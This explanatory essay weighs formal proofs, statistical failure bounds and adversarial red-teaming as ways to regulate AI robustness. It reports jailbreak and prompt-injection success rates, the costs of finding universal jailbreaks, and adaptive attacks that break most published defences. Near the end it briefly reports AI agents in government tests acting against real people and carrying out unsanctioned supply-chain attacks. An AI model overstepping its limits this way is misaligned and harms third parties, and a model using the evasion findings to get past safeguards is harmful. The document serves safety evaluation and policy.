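Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a more flexible scheme. A guarantee in their sense has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
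- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

A robustness certificate can be read as a small example of the approach Dalrymple and colleagues propose. Its world model is an attacker who can change an input by a limited amount, its specification is that the answer stays the same, and its verifier is the certifier. Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees about real harm, which need much richer world models.

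Proponents of requiring proofs would make developers responsible for demonstrating the safety of any system above some threshold of risk or capability. Testing alone would not be enough, because testers can miss serious faults. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. Proponents also compare AI to civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

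Engineers do not prove that a bridge will stand, so the bridge comparison supports quantified safety margins more than it supports proof. Besides proof, Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a sound upper limit on the probability of harm or, in harder cases, an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation. A mandate based on their proposal would therefore overlap with one that required statistical bounds, though they doubt any bound that depends on future inputs resembling the test inputs.

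The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas through *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched and now advises. The programme began in 2024 and is due to end in 2027. Its original aims were to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a verified layer between the AI system and the outside world.

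The programme has since changed course. ARIA (2025) said it had dropped a planned machine-learning phase because it expected AI developers to produce many of the needed capabilities anyway. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million into tools for modelling and proof, and cancelled a planned funding round on physical systems. It is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help write proofs for production software and hardware. The programme still includes theoretical work on systems that contain neural networks, but its first results will concern conventional software and chips. It therefore offers little immediate help to regulators who want proofs about image classifiers, and even less to those who want proofs about AI assistants.

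### Proofs about models and the physical world

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the harms people fear happen in the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. They proved nothing about the parachute, the terrain or a faulty transistor. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would lower the failure rate only to about 40%.

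Richer guarantees would need models that do not exist. Dickson considers a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless, which would require predicting its effects on a human body. In 2022, leading researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complex.

Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. The problem is worse for a chatbot, whose users see only the responses sent over the internet. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) says the quality of formal evidence depends partly on how well the verified model matches the system that was built. Ammann accepts that an outsider needs good reason to believe that a proof concerns the right system. One possible remedy is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that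 a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but not with the conclusion. Omohundro argued that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones with verification in mind, and each branch of engineering already has formal models to build on. Another reader objected that Dickson had attacked only the most ambitious version of the idea. Proving that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain listed pathogens, for example, would not require simulating the human body.

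A third commenter drew what seems to be the most useful distinction. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, since this concerns only the program's own behaviour. It is harder to prove that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database, because the proof would need a description of every system the program might affect.

A robustness certificate for a narrow classifier is like the motor example, because it concerns only the network's arithmetic. It states that no change of up to 8/255 per pixel value alters a label. Dickson's objection applies again at the camera, where only physical evidence can show whether paint, rain or a sticker keeps the image within that limit. For an assistant, a guarantee of "no harmful output" is closer to the database example, because the harm depends on what people do with an answer. Dickson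 makes this point about disinformation, arguing that the developer of a world model would not even know whose minds to include in it.

### What cheaper proofs can and cannot supply

The labor involved used to be reason enough not to require proofs of large systems. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 27 person-years. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, argues that AI is removing this obstacle. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, off-the-shelf models wrote code with a valid proof for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. In 2026 a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found on almost every computer, in the proof language Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

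Such proofs help protect software from attackers. In a US defence programme that ran from 2012 to 2017, expert testers failed to break verified flight-control software, including software for a manned helicopter. A robustness mandate could also benefit from verified software. Besides the bug that let a fragile digit classifier pass as robust, Tobler and colleagues found a second bug in the same certifier and a weakness caused by floating-point arithmetic. If AI makes verified code cheap, regulators could reasonably require certifiers to be verified.

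The saving is less direct for the network itself. A programmer whose proof fails can rewrite the faulty lines, but a developer whose network is not robust usually has to train it again, however good the prover. For networks that control physical systems, Ammann's programme plan suggests another use of AI, which is to search for Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function gives each state of a system a number that falls as the system runs, much like the energy of a pendulum slowing down. Such a function shows that the system will settle. It is far easier to check than to find, so a small, trusted program could check the functions that AI finds.

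None of this supplies the specification. The benchmark gave the models a specification for every task. zlib's main property fits in one sentence, but that sentence is incomplete, since a program that returned every file unchanged when compressing and decompressing would satisfy it. Ammann acknowledges that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, and that getting these right for a real system remains hard. As AI takes over the search for proofs, people will have to focus on checking the specifications.

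Young goes further in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, arguing that attempts to specify correct behaviour face fundamental limits. Part of the argument is that when a system checks the meaning of its own behaviour, even simplified forms of the problem are NP-complete. That result alone should not deter a regulator, because NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and chip designers have long used solvers for NP-complete problems in routine checks. Stating what an assistant must never do is a more serious difficulty, and faster solvers do not reduce it. The specification for a road-sign classifier is easy to write, but its robustness radius has to be based on evidence about what attackers do to road signs.

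## The case for requiring a statistical bound on failures

Engineers certify a jet engine by estimating how often it will fail and showing that the aircraft stays safe at that rate, not by proving that it will never fail. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes regulating high-risk AI in a similar way. An authority would set a maximum failure rate, and the developer would have to show by testing that the system does not exceed it. The evidence would be a statistical bound, an upper limit on the failure rate for inputs drawn at random. Testers would not need the model's weights, so the rule could cover models that are too large to verify or that companies keep secret.

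### Separating the political choice from the measurement

In the first stage, a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability and the operating domain, meaning the variations the system must tolerate, such as sensor noise or different phrasings of a question. In the second stage, the developer or an outside laboratory tests the system and computes an upper bound on its failure rate. The system passes only if this bound is no higher than the acceptable probability.

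Levy and Perl separate the stages because no engineering calculation can settle how many failures a society should tolerate. They compare the decision to setting a speed limit, where a society accepts some accidents in exchange for mobility. Unless a limit on failures is set publicly, developers make this choice themselves, often without stating it, when they pick a training objective or a deployment threshold.

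The separation also has practical benefits. People who think the permitted rate is too high can challenge the authority without disputing the measurement, and engineers can improve the test without reopening the political debate over the rate. Anyone who repeats the test with the same settings can confirm or refute the certificate. After an update, the laboratory only has to sample the new version. Sampling would suit regulators who lack the staff to inspect a model's internals.

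### How RoMA and gRoMA estimate a failure rate

For the second stage, Levy and Perl rely on two existing tools. RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment), which Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, introduced, estimates the failure rate around a single input:

1. It makes many randomly altered copies of the input, often 1,000, and keeps every change within a set limit.
2. It runs each copy through the model and records the highest confidence score that the model gives to any wrong answer, meaning any answer other than its original one.
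3. It tests whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the bell curve. If they don't, it applies the Box-Cox transformation, which rescales the scores with a power function to make them more bell-shaped, and tests again. If the second test also fails, it returns no result.
4. It calculates the mean and standard deviation and uses the bell curve to work out what share of scores would exceed a chosen threshold. That share is the estimated failure rate.

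In one of Levy and Katz's examples, the scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. A threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. The estimated failure rate was the share of a bell curve beyond that point, about 4%.

RoMA counts a wrong answer as a failure only if the model's confidence in it is at least 60%. Levy and Katz reason that a safety-critical system should warn its operator when its confidence is lower than that. A product without such a warning would make mistakes that the test does not count. The authority would therefore also have to set this threshold, although Levy and Perl's first stage covers only the failure probability and the operating domain.

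gRoMA, the second tool, extends the estimate from single inputs to a whole class, such as all images of pedestrians. It runs RoMA on a sample of correctly classified images from the class and averages the results. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely a sample average is to be far from the true average. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, tried this on a classifier of small photographs, with 100 images for each of ten classes. The robustness scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes.

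Reporting failure rates by class is useful because an average can obscure a high rate in one class. In Levy and Katz's earlier experiment, the estimated failure rate was 2.9% for cats and 0.6% for trucks. They suggest that a buyer of a traffic-sign reader might set a stricter standard for stop signs than for parking signs. But the score also depends on who chooses the images. The *gRoMA* researchers focused on a single type of airliner for the aeroplane class and expected a high score as a result.

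The error margin in that experiment was five percentage points, so a score of 99.5% is compatible with a failure rate above 5%. This margin is valid only if individual scores stay within five standard deviations of their mean, which was assumed. If the scores could lie anywhere between 0 and 100%, Hoeffding's inequality would guarantee only that the chance of a 100-image average overstating robustness by more than five points is at most 61%.

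### How the estimates compare with exact counts

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) checked RoMA against an algorithm called Exact Count, which keeps dividing the permitted inputs into smaller regions until each is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, then adds up the unsafe share. On six small artificial networks, the two methods agreed to within one percentage point. RoMA took about 8 minutes per network, and Exact Count took between 4 minutes and an hour.

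The researchers also tried both methods on five collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons each, from the same family that Katz and colleagues verified with exact search. RoMA finished each in under 16 minutes, but Exact Count had not finished any after 24 hours. Levy and Perl describe the close agreement as if it extended to these networks, but there were no exact figures to compare with RoMA's.

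The six networks that both methods could handle failed on about 11% to 95% of inputs. An error of one percentage point is tolerable at those rates, but it is ten million times a permitted failure rate of one in a billion. The comparison therefore supports using RoMA to measure frequent failures, but it provides almost no evidence about how well RoMA measures rare ones.

### What the normality assumption buys and risks

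RoMA estimates the rate of events that do not appear in its sample by assuming that values beyond the sampled range still follow a normal distribution. The largest of 1,000 values from a normal distribution is usually a little over three standard deviations above the mean, while an event with a probability of one in a billion lies six standard deviations above it.

The normality test cannot check this, because it uses only the sampled values. Suppose that one altered copy in a million falls in a small region where the model is confidently wrong. A sample of 1,000 copies will miss the region 99.9% of the time. The scores may then look normally distributed, and RoMA may report a failure rate far below the true one. Levy and Perl acknowledge that missing such a region could lead to "falsely certifying an unsafe system".

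The normality assumption also fails detectably in many cases. Levy and Katz found that the scores were normally distributed for fewer than 13% of 10,000 test images. With the transformation, RoMA returned a result in 82% of runs in one experiment and 90% in another.

The method is harder to apply to language models. Levy, Ashrov and Katz tested two versions of a model with 110 million parameters that labels sentences as positive or negative. When they replaced words with similar ones, the scores followed a normal distribution for 82% of sentences with one version and 75% with the other. When they introduced typing errors, the scores were not normally distributed even after the transformation. The estimates still came within 0.2 percentage points of an exhaustive check, which found robustness of about 94%. But a sample can measure a failure rate of about 6% without assuming a normal distribution,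 so this result doesn't show that the method would work for rare failures.

When the scores are not normally distributed, Levy and Perl offer two alternatives. The developer can check every possible variation, which is impractical for large models. Or the developer can switch to a similar operating domain where the scores are normal, for example by testing word substitutions instead of typing errors, and flag what remains uncertified. The second option undermines the separation between the two stages. If the authority included typing errors because users make them, a developer who drops them to obtain a valid statistic has not met the requirement.

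Both versions of the model were also classifiers with two possible answers. RoMA records a model's confidence in wrong answers, but an assistant that writes free text has no fixed list of them. Because the method requires confidence scores, an outside laboratory could not apply it to a service that returns only text.

### How many trials a rare failure takes

Testers can avoid the normality assumption by counting failures directly. If n independent trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a guide to small medical trials, uses this formula for adverse events, and the same arithmetic applies to a unanimous vote in randomized smoothing. For large n, the limit is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

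Drug-safety specialists use the same "rule of 3" when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. For an AI system, it gives the following minimum numbers of trials, all without a failure:

| Failure rate to be shown | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |

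A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the last row would then require 4.7 billion trials.

A computer that classifies 1,000 images a second would finish three billion trials in about 35 days. Making those trials independent is harder. Tests on three billion noisy copies of 100 photographs show how the model behaves around those photographs, but provide little information about other scenes. Someone also has to label each new scene correctly.

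Hoeffding's inequality requires far more images. Levy and Perl write that a developer could use it to calculate in advance the sample size for a one-in-a-billion target at 99% confidence, but they do not give the number. For scores between 0 and 1, it is ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²), or about 2.3 billion billion images. The inequality holds however the scores are distributed within their range, and halving its margin takes four times as many images.

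### The automatic-braking example

Levy and Perl illustrate their scheme with a camera system that brakes a car when it detects a pedestrian. They borrow aviation's target of one failure in a billion operating hours and divide this allowance among three causes: glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. They weight each cause by how often the car encounters it.

As an invented example, suppose noise is always present, glare occurs 5% of the time and the lens is scratched 1% of the time. The authority could allow 0.6 failures per billion hours from noise, 4 per billion hours of glare and 20 per billion hours with a scratched lens. Weighted by how often each condition occurs, these rates add up to 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1 failure per billion hours, which is the permitted budget. A developer who missed the target could see which condition was responsible and retrain the model for it.

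The example describes a procedure and includes no measured failure rate, so it doesn't show that any braking system could pass. The units also differ, since the target is a rate per hour and RoMA estimates a probability per altered image. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, show how to convert one into the other. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, so if any misread picture counts as a failure, the permitted rate is about 2.8 failures per 100 trillion pictures. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take about 108 trillion trials without a failure, or some 3,400 years at 1,000 pictures a second. A real system could combine several pictures before deciding, which would relax the limit for each picture. But successive pictures are similar, so errors are likely to come in runs.

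Butler and Finelli, who studied conventional software at NASA, concluded that testing from the outside cannot establish very low failure rates for real-time systems. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running continuously, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Systems that receive few inputs are easier to test; if the system received only one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected wait would be about 1.3 years.

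Statistical bounds are most practical for narrow products with moderate reliability targets. For evidence that a scan classifier errs less than once in 10,000 cases, a hospital would need to test it on about 30,000 correctly labelled scans and find no errors. Such a test would be expensive but possible.

### Random failures and chosen failures

A more serious objection is that a low failure rate under random changes does not rule out failures an attacker can find, even if testers measure the rate perfectly. Suppose a regulator permits one failure in a billion, and one in a trillion random changes to an image makes a pedestrian detector miss the pedestrian. The detector passes, with a failure rate a thousand times below the limit. Three billion random trials would have only a 0.3% chance of finding the fault. But an attacker who has the model's weights can use the gradient to search for it.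 Once they find a change that works, they can use it on that image every time, against every car that runs the same model.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, explain why errors that random noise rarely causes can still be close to the original image. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image moves it an l2 distance of about 5.5, but typically only about 0.1 in any given direction. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, a 1% error rate in this noise means the nearest error is only 0.23 away. At an error rate of one in a trillion, the nearest error is still only about 0.7 away, an eighth of the distance that the noise usually moves the image. Ford and colleagues found that real image classifiers come close to this pattern.

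*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured failures under random changes and under attack on the same models. Three versions of a classifier for small photographs kept the right answer under almost all random changes of up to 0.03 per pixel value, but their accuracy under a strong attack differed greatly.

| Training method | Right answers kept under random changes | Accuracy under strong attack |
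|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.64% | 0% |
| Training with random noise | 99.12% | 0% |
| Training on adversarial examples | 99.63% | 46.34% |

A rule requiring 99% robustness to random changes would approve both of the last two models, although one of them has no resistance to attack. Randomized smoothing also uses random samples, but its certificates bound the worst case within their radius.

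Levy and Perl's certificate covers only failures that arise without an adversary. Levy and Katz defend the same restriction for aircraft, arguing that systems in wide, long-term use are more likely to encounter random disturbances than inputs crafted by an attacker. This argument is reasonable for scratches on a sensor that outsiders can't reach, but much less convincing for a car that reads signs on public roads or an assistant that reads email from strangers.

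Random testing is more useful for rejecting an AI assistant than for approving one. Levy and Perl cite Stanovsky and colleagues' finding that small changes in the format of a harmful request made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time. If a model fails on 5% of such variations, 59 random trials have a 95% chance of exposing at least one failure. A model that passed a much larger test could still eventually comply if a user kept rewriting a refused request.

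## The case for requiring adversarial testing instead

Red-teamers deliberately look for the failures that an attacker would search for, which random tests rarely find. A regulator might prefer their evidence to a certificate because certificates are easy to misread and because red-teamers can examine systems that nobody knows how to certify.

### How certificates can mislead

Cullen and colleagues stress that a wrong answer can receive a certificate, and so can an input that an attacker has already altered. Researchers can discard such certificates in experiments because they know the right answers, but those answers aren't available when a product is in use. A road-sign reader that reports a large certified radius may have misread the sign in a way that small changes to the image would not correct.

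An attacker often stops just after the answer changes, so altered inputs may tend to have small certified radii. Cullen and colleagues call this a heuristic with no theory behind it. They think a deployer can reliably act only on a missing certificate. They accept that the answer stays the same if the attacker's budget is smaller than the radius, but a company with a public product can rarely be sure the budget is that small.

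Access to certificates can also help an attacker. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested an attack that uses the target's own certificates. It produced norm-minimising adversarial examples, those with the smallest possible change, 74% more often than comparable attacks. The median change was over 10% smaller, which makes it harder to detect. The attack doesn't make a sound certificate false, because the adversarial examples still lie outside the certified radius.

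Cullen, Liu and colleagues recommend keeping certificates strictly confidential. A mandate could be mostly compatible with this, since a regulator can publish certified accuracy for a whole test set without releasing the radius of each input. Secrecy also does little to protect a model whose weights the attacker already has, because the attacker can run the certifier too. The advice is, however, a reason not to show users a radius with every answer.

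A more general worry is that companies will read too much into the word "guarantee". Cullen and colleagues fear that a company with a certified model will see no need for other security measures, even against attacks outside the certificate's norm and radius. They cite warnings from researchers that companies may use the guarantees of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what published data can reveal about any one person, as window dressing. They also note that a small organisation might satisfy its auditors just by recording its certificates. A legal mandate could strengthen the temptation to rely on certificates alone, because companies would need them to sell their systems.

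Defenders of certification can reply that even a partial improvement helps. Cullen and colleagues agree, but expect the false sense of security to draw attention away from other defences. They also consider the objection that researchers develop certificates for technical users and can work out how to present them later. They answer that people without technical training will also rely on the results, and may overestimate them if nobody explains the limits.

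This prediction about complacency is plausible, but Cullen and colleagues offer no case in which a certificate made a deployer careless. Few companies use certificates, so there has been little chance to observe one. A company could also advertise a passed red-team test just as misleadingly. Cullen and colleagues want larger guarantees, fair comparisons of cost, test data closer to real use, and code that outsiders can audit, but they do not propose replacing certification with testing. Their criticism is a reason not to rely on certificates alone, but the case for requiring testing instead needs separate support.

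### Testing systems that nobody can certify

A red team must be able to send inputs to a system and recognise a failure. It doesn't need a particular network architecture, a fixed list of answers or, in many cases, the model's weights. It can test the whole product, including the filters around the model and the tools the model uses.

Testers can also try attacks that no norm describes. For assistants, the main ones are jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material the model reads, such as a web page. Neither has to start from a correct input, so a certified radius does not apply. Narrow products also face attacks that a norm describes poorly, such as stickers on road signs. A tester can put a sticker on a real sign and photograph it in the rain.

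A successful attack also gives the developer something specific to fix. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, has tested leading models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the first two years of results. In joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse, AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work for many different harmful requests.

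### Measuring how hard a system is to break

AISI measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that, for biological misuse, this time rose from about 10 minutes to 7 hours between two models released six months apart. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every system covered by the report.

The time needed also depends on the type of harm. Davies, a researcher at AISI, gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. An average over all topics would hide that difference. Davies also found that a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to jailbreaks, and attributed the improvement to engineering effort. This suggests that safeguards will not improve automatically as models become more capable, which supports some kind of mandate.

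Another measure is cost. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that the research group FAR.AI ran on the leading models of four companies in June and July 2026. The group used 360 harmful requests in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area. To save money, the group first tried each attack on a small sample of requests and ran it on the full set only if it passed.

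A program assembled 1,000 attacks at random from known components, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. Timm and colleagues used the random attacks to estimate how much someone would have to spend to find one universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
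| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

These figures let a buyer compare developers, which is difficult when each describes its safeguards in its own terms. They also show how much the tester's skill matters. Against Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's.

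Developers also publish measurements. In February 2026, Anthropic released success rates for prompt injections against its model Claude Opus 4.6, broken down by setting and number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without added safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding setting, all 200 attempts failed.

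A success rate for single attempts can therefore mislead in either direction. It understates the risk from a persistent attacker, but extrapolating from it can overstate that risk. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 98% of the time, yet the measured rate was still below 80% after 200 attempts. Some of the tested cases must have been much harder to break than others. Testers have to measure the rate for 200 attempts because they can't calculate it from the rate for one.

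Outside tests supplement the developers' own. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. But a model can rank well and still fail many times. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran with AISI, participants repeatedly broke every model, for every type of forbidden behaviour.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

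A failure is easy to recognise in a road-sign reader, but developers and testers can disagree about whether an attack on an assistant worked. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker announced a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 shortly after Anthropic released it in June 2026, and the company replied that it was not a real one.

Anthropic has since published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The score depends on four things:

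- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could learn of it.

The first criterion makes the score depend on the date. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have given attackers something new just before then, but today it would score 0 because every scanner detects the flaw. Scoring this way is sensible for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, but it complicates a legal standard, since the same behaviour could fail a test one year and pass it the next. A regulator would also hesitate to adopt a scale written by a company it regulates.

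Testing an assistant usually requires software to judge thousands of responses, and that software makes mistakes too. Timm and colleagues compared their automated graders with human judgements of 600 responses. The graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the responses that were not jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of those that were. In biology they missed 33%. The published counts of universal jailbreaks are therefore probably too low. An attack must score 75% to count as universal, and if the misses were spread evenly, one that worked on every biology request would score only 67%. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because the tests found ten universal biology jailbreaks in an older Grok model.

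### Twelve defences under stronger attacks

The value of a test depends heavily on how hard the testers try. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, re-examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the inventors had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but the paper's adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

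| Type of defence | Number tested | Result of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Success rates above 95% for all three |
| Training on examples of attacks | 3 | Success rates of 96% to 100% |
| Filters that screen inputs or outputs | 4 | Success rates above 90% for three and 71% for one |
| Checks that rely on information hidden from the attacker | 2 | A success rate of 95% for one; the other did about as well as no defence |

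The same defences did far better against fixed test sets than against adaptive attacks. Attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of the prompt-based defences, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against one of the trained models, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. In a selected set of scenarios, the contestants collectively succeeded in every one, while an automated attack succeeded in 69%. An earlier paper, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), found that human testers who could hold a conversation with the model succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences with reported failure rates below 10% under automated, single-message attacks.

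Nasr and colleagues note that simple, cheap programs break the defences of image classifiers far more effectively than people can. A laboratory could therefore test a road-sign classifier with a strong standard attack, adapted where necessary to the product's defences, and another laboratory could repeat the test. Testing an assistant, by contrast, still requires skilled people, who are expensive and whose results are harder to reproduce.

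The study has limits as evidence about commercial products. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks plenty of computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken at all, and did not measure how much effort it took. They used different benchmarks for different defences, so the success rates cannot be used to rank them. Most of the 12 defences were individual methods from research papers, whereas companies usually combine several safeguards. Combining filters did not stop the attacks in the study's experiments, although Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

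Determined testers exposed weaknesses that the inventors had missed, which is a reason to require determined testing. But the inventors had also tested their defences, and most had obtained excellent results, which a rule requiring only "adversarial testing" would have accepted.

### What a passed test can show

Fixed test sets make systems look safer than they are for several reasons. Their attacks worked against an earlier model, and developers have had time to block them. Developers also train some defences on the same kinds of attacks that later appear in the test, so a good score may reflect that training. Real attackers can try attacks that the test set doesn't include. Nasr and colleagues observe that defences with near-zero failure rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

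Timm and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by adapting known methods instead of copying public prompts word for word, but their attacks were still fixed in advance. They left out methods that adjust to the target's responses because these would have cost too much to run across the whole test, though they acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The $14,000 figure therefore estimates what someone would spend searching at random with FAR.AI's toolkit, and an attacker with a better method might spend less.

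Even within the toolkit, a test that finds no universal jailbreaks could miss many of them. The toolkit's components can be combined into more than 100 million different attacks. If the 1,000 random attacks are treated as a simple random sample of these, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the share that are universal jailbreaks, or about 300,000 attacks. An attacker needs only one, and can reuse it or pass it on. Expert hours and dollars measure what it takes to discover a jailbreak, but the next person to use it may need very little time or money.

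More testing narrows the gap but cannot close it. As Nasr and colleagues put it, a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Testing is therefore a poor substitute for a meaningful certificate where one is available, as it may be for a narrow image classifier. In those cases, testing is better used to examine the attacks that the certificate doesn't cover.

A failed adversarial test is much stronger evidence of insecurity than a passed one is of security. FAR.AI built its Minimal Standard for Safeguards on this difference. Under it, a model should withstand a defined set of accessible attacks that other companies' deployed defences already stop. Timm and colleagues say that meeting the standard does not make a model secure, but that one that fails lacks safeguards its developer could have added. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a clean result as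 "not a certificate of safety" and suggests that governments could make the standard a condition of public procurement. Two of the four models would currently have trouble meeting the standard.

Requiring adversarial testing seems workable as a legal minimum. A stricter rule, that testers must find no jailbreaks at all, would be much harder to apply. It would have excluded every system in AISI's report and would reward companies that hired weak testers. A pass mark based on effort makes more sense, such as a minimum number of expert hours without a serious failure.

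### What a testing standard would have to specify

The EU's AI Act leaves open how an auditor should check a system's robustness. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) tries to fill this kind of gap with 43 requirements for a robustness audit, drawn from 74 earlier studies. When 128 practitioners rated these requirements, about 81% of the ratings expressed agreement. The paper adds one more requirement in response to comments.

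That figure shows that the list is broadly acceptable, but nobody has yet measured how well its requirements perform in real audits. About 40% of the respondents had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness. The list is most useful for checking what a testing standard might leave out.

An audit has to start from a specific claim. Owotogbe and colleagues want the claim to name the parts of the system under test, the kinds of attack or disturbance, the conditions of use and the acceptable result. It should also justify any exclusions. A claim such as "No method in the test obtains usable answers to more than 75% of these requests" would qualify, unlike "The assistant resists jailbreaks", because a tester could disprove it.

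The scope of testing should include components from other companies. Owotogbe and colleagues added this requirement after practitioners pointed out that many products depend on outside models and services that an auditor cannot inspect. A firm that builds a customer-service assistant on another company's model may not know how the developer trained the model or when it changes. The auditor should then state how the lack of access limits the conclusion. The auditor should do the same for any other limit on access, since a team that can only send prompts may miss failures that a team with the weights would find.

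None of the 44 requirements is specifically about attacker effort. Under the closest ones, auditors must report how time and money limited the tests and explain the settings of their tools. This is a serious omission for adversarial testing, because the results for Claude Opus 4.6 depended on the number of attempts, those for Grok 4.5 on the skill of the person who chose the attacks, and those for the 12 defences on whether the attacks were adaptive. A standard should therefore set the testers' hours, computing budget, number of attempts and expertise, and how much they know about the defences. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers full details of the defences.

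The standard also has to specify who does the testing. A red team's job is to find failures, but the developer that pays for it may prefer that it find none. Owotogbe and colleagues propose that the audit disclose who chose and funded the auditor, and whether the auditor helped build the system. Government institutes avoid some of these conflicts, but their testing has its own risks. AISI paused its most dangerous cybersecurity tests in 2026 after AI agents in one of them acted against real people and organisations. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

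A test result applies to one version of a system in one configuration. Owotogbe and colleagues would have the report identify the system, model, data and test conditions, and have the operator's logs record model versions and settings. The settings can matter as much as the model. Timm and colleagues note that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer before answering. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, it turned off the filters that block cyberattacks to see what the model would attempt. A buyer should therefore not read the results in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) as a test of the finished product.

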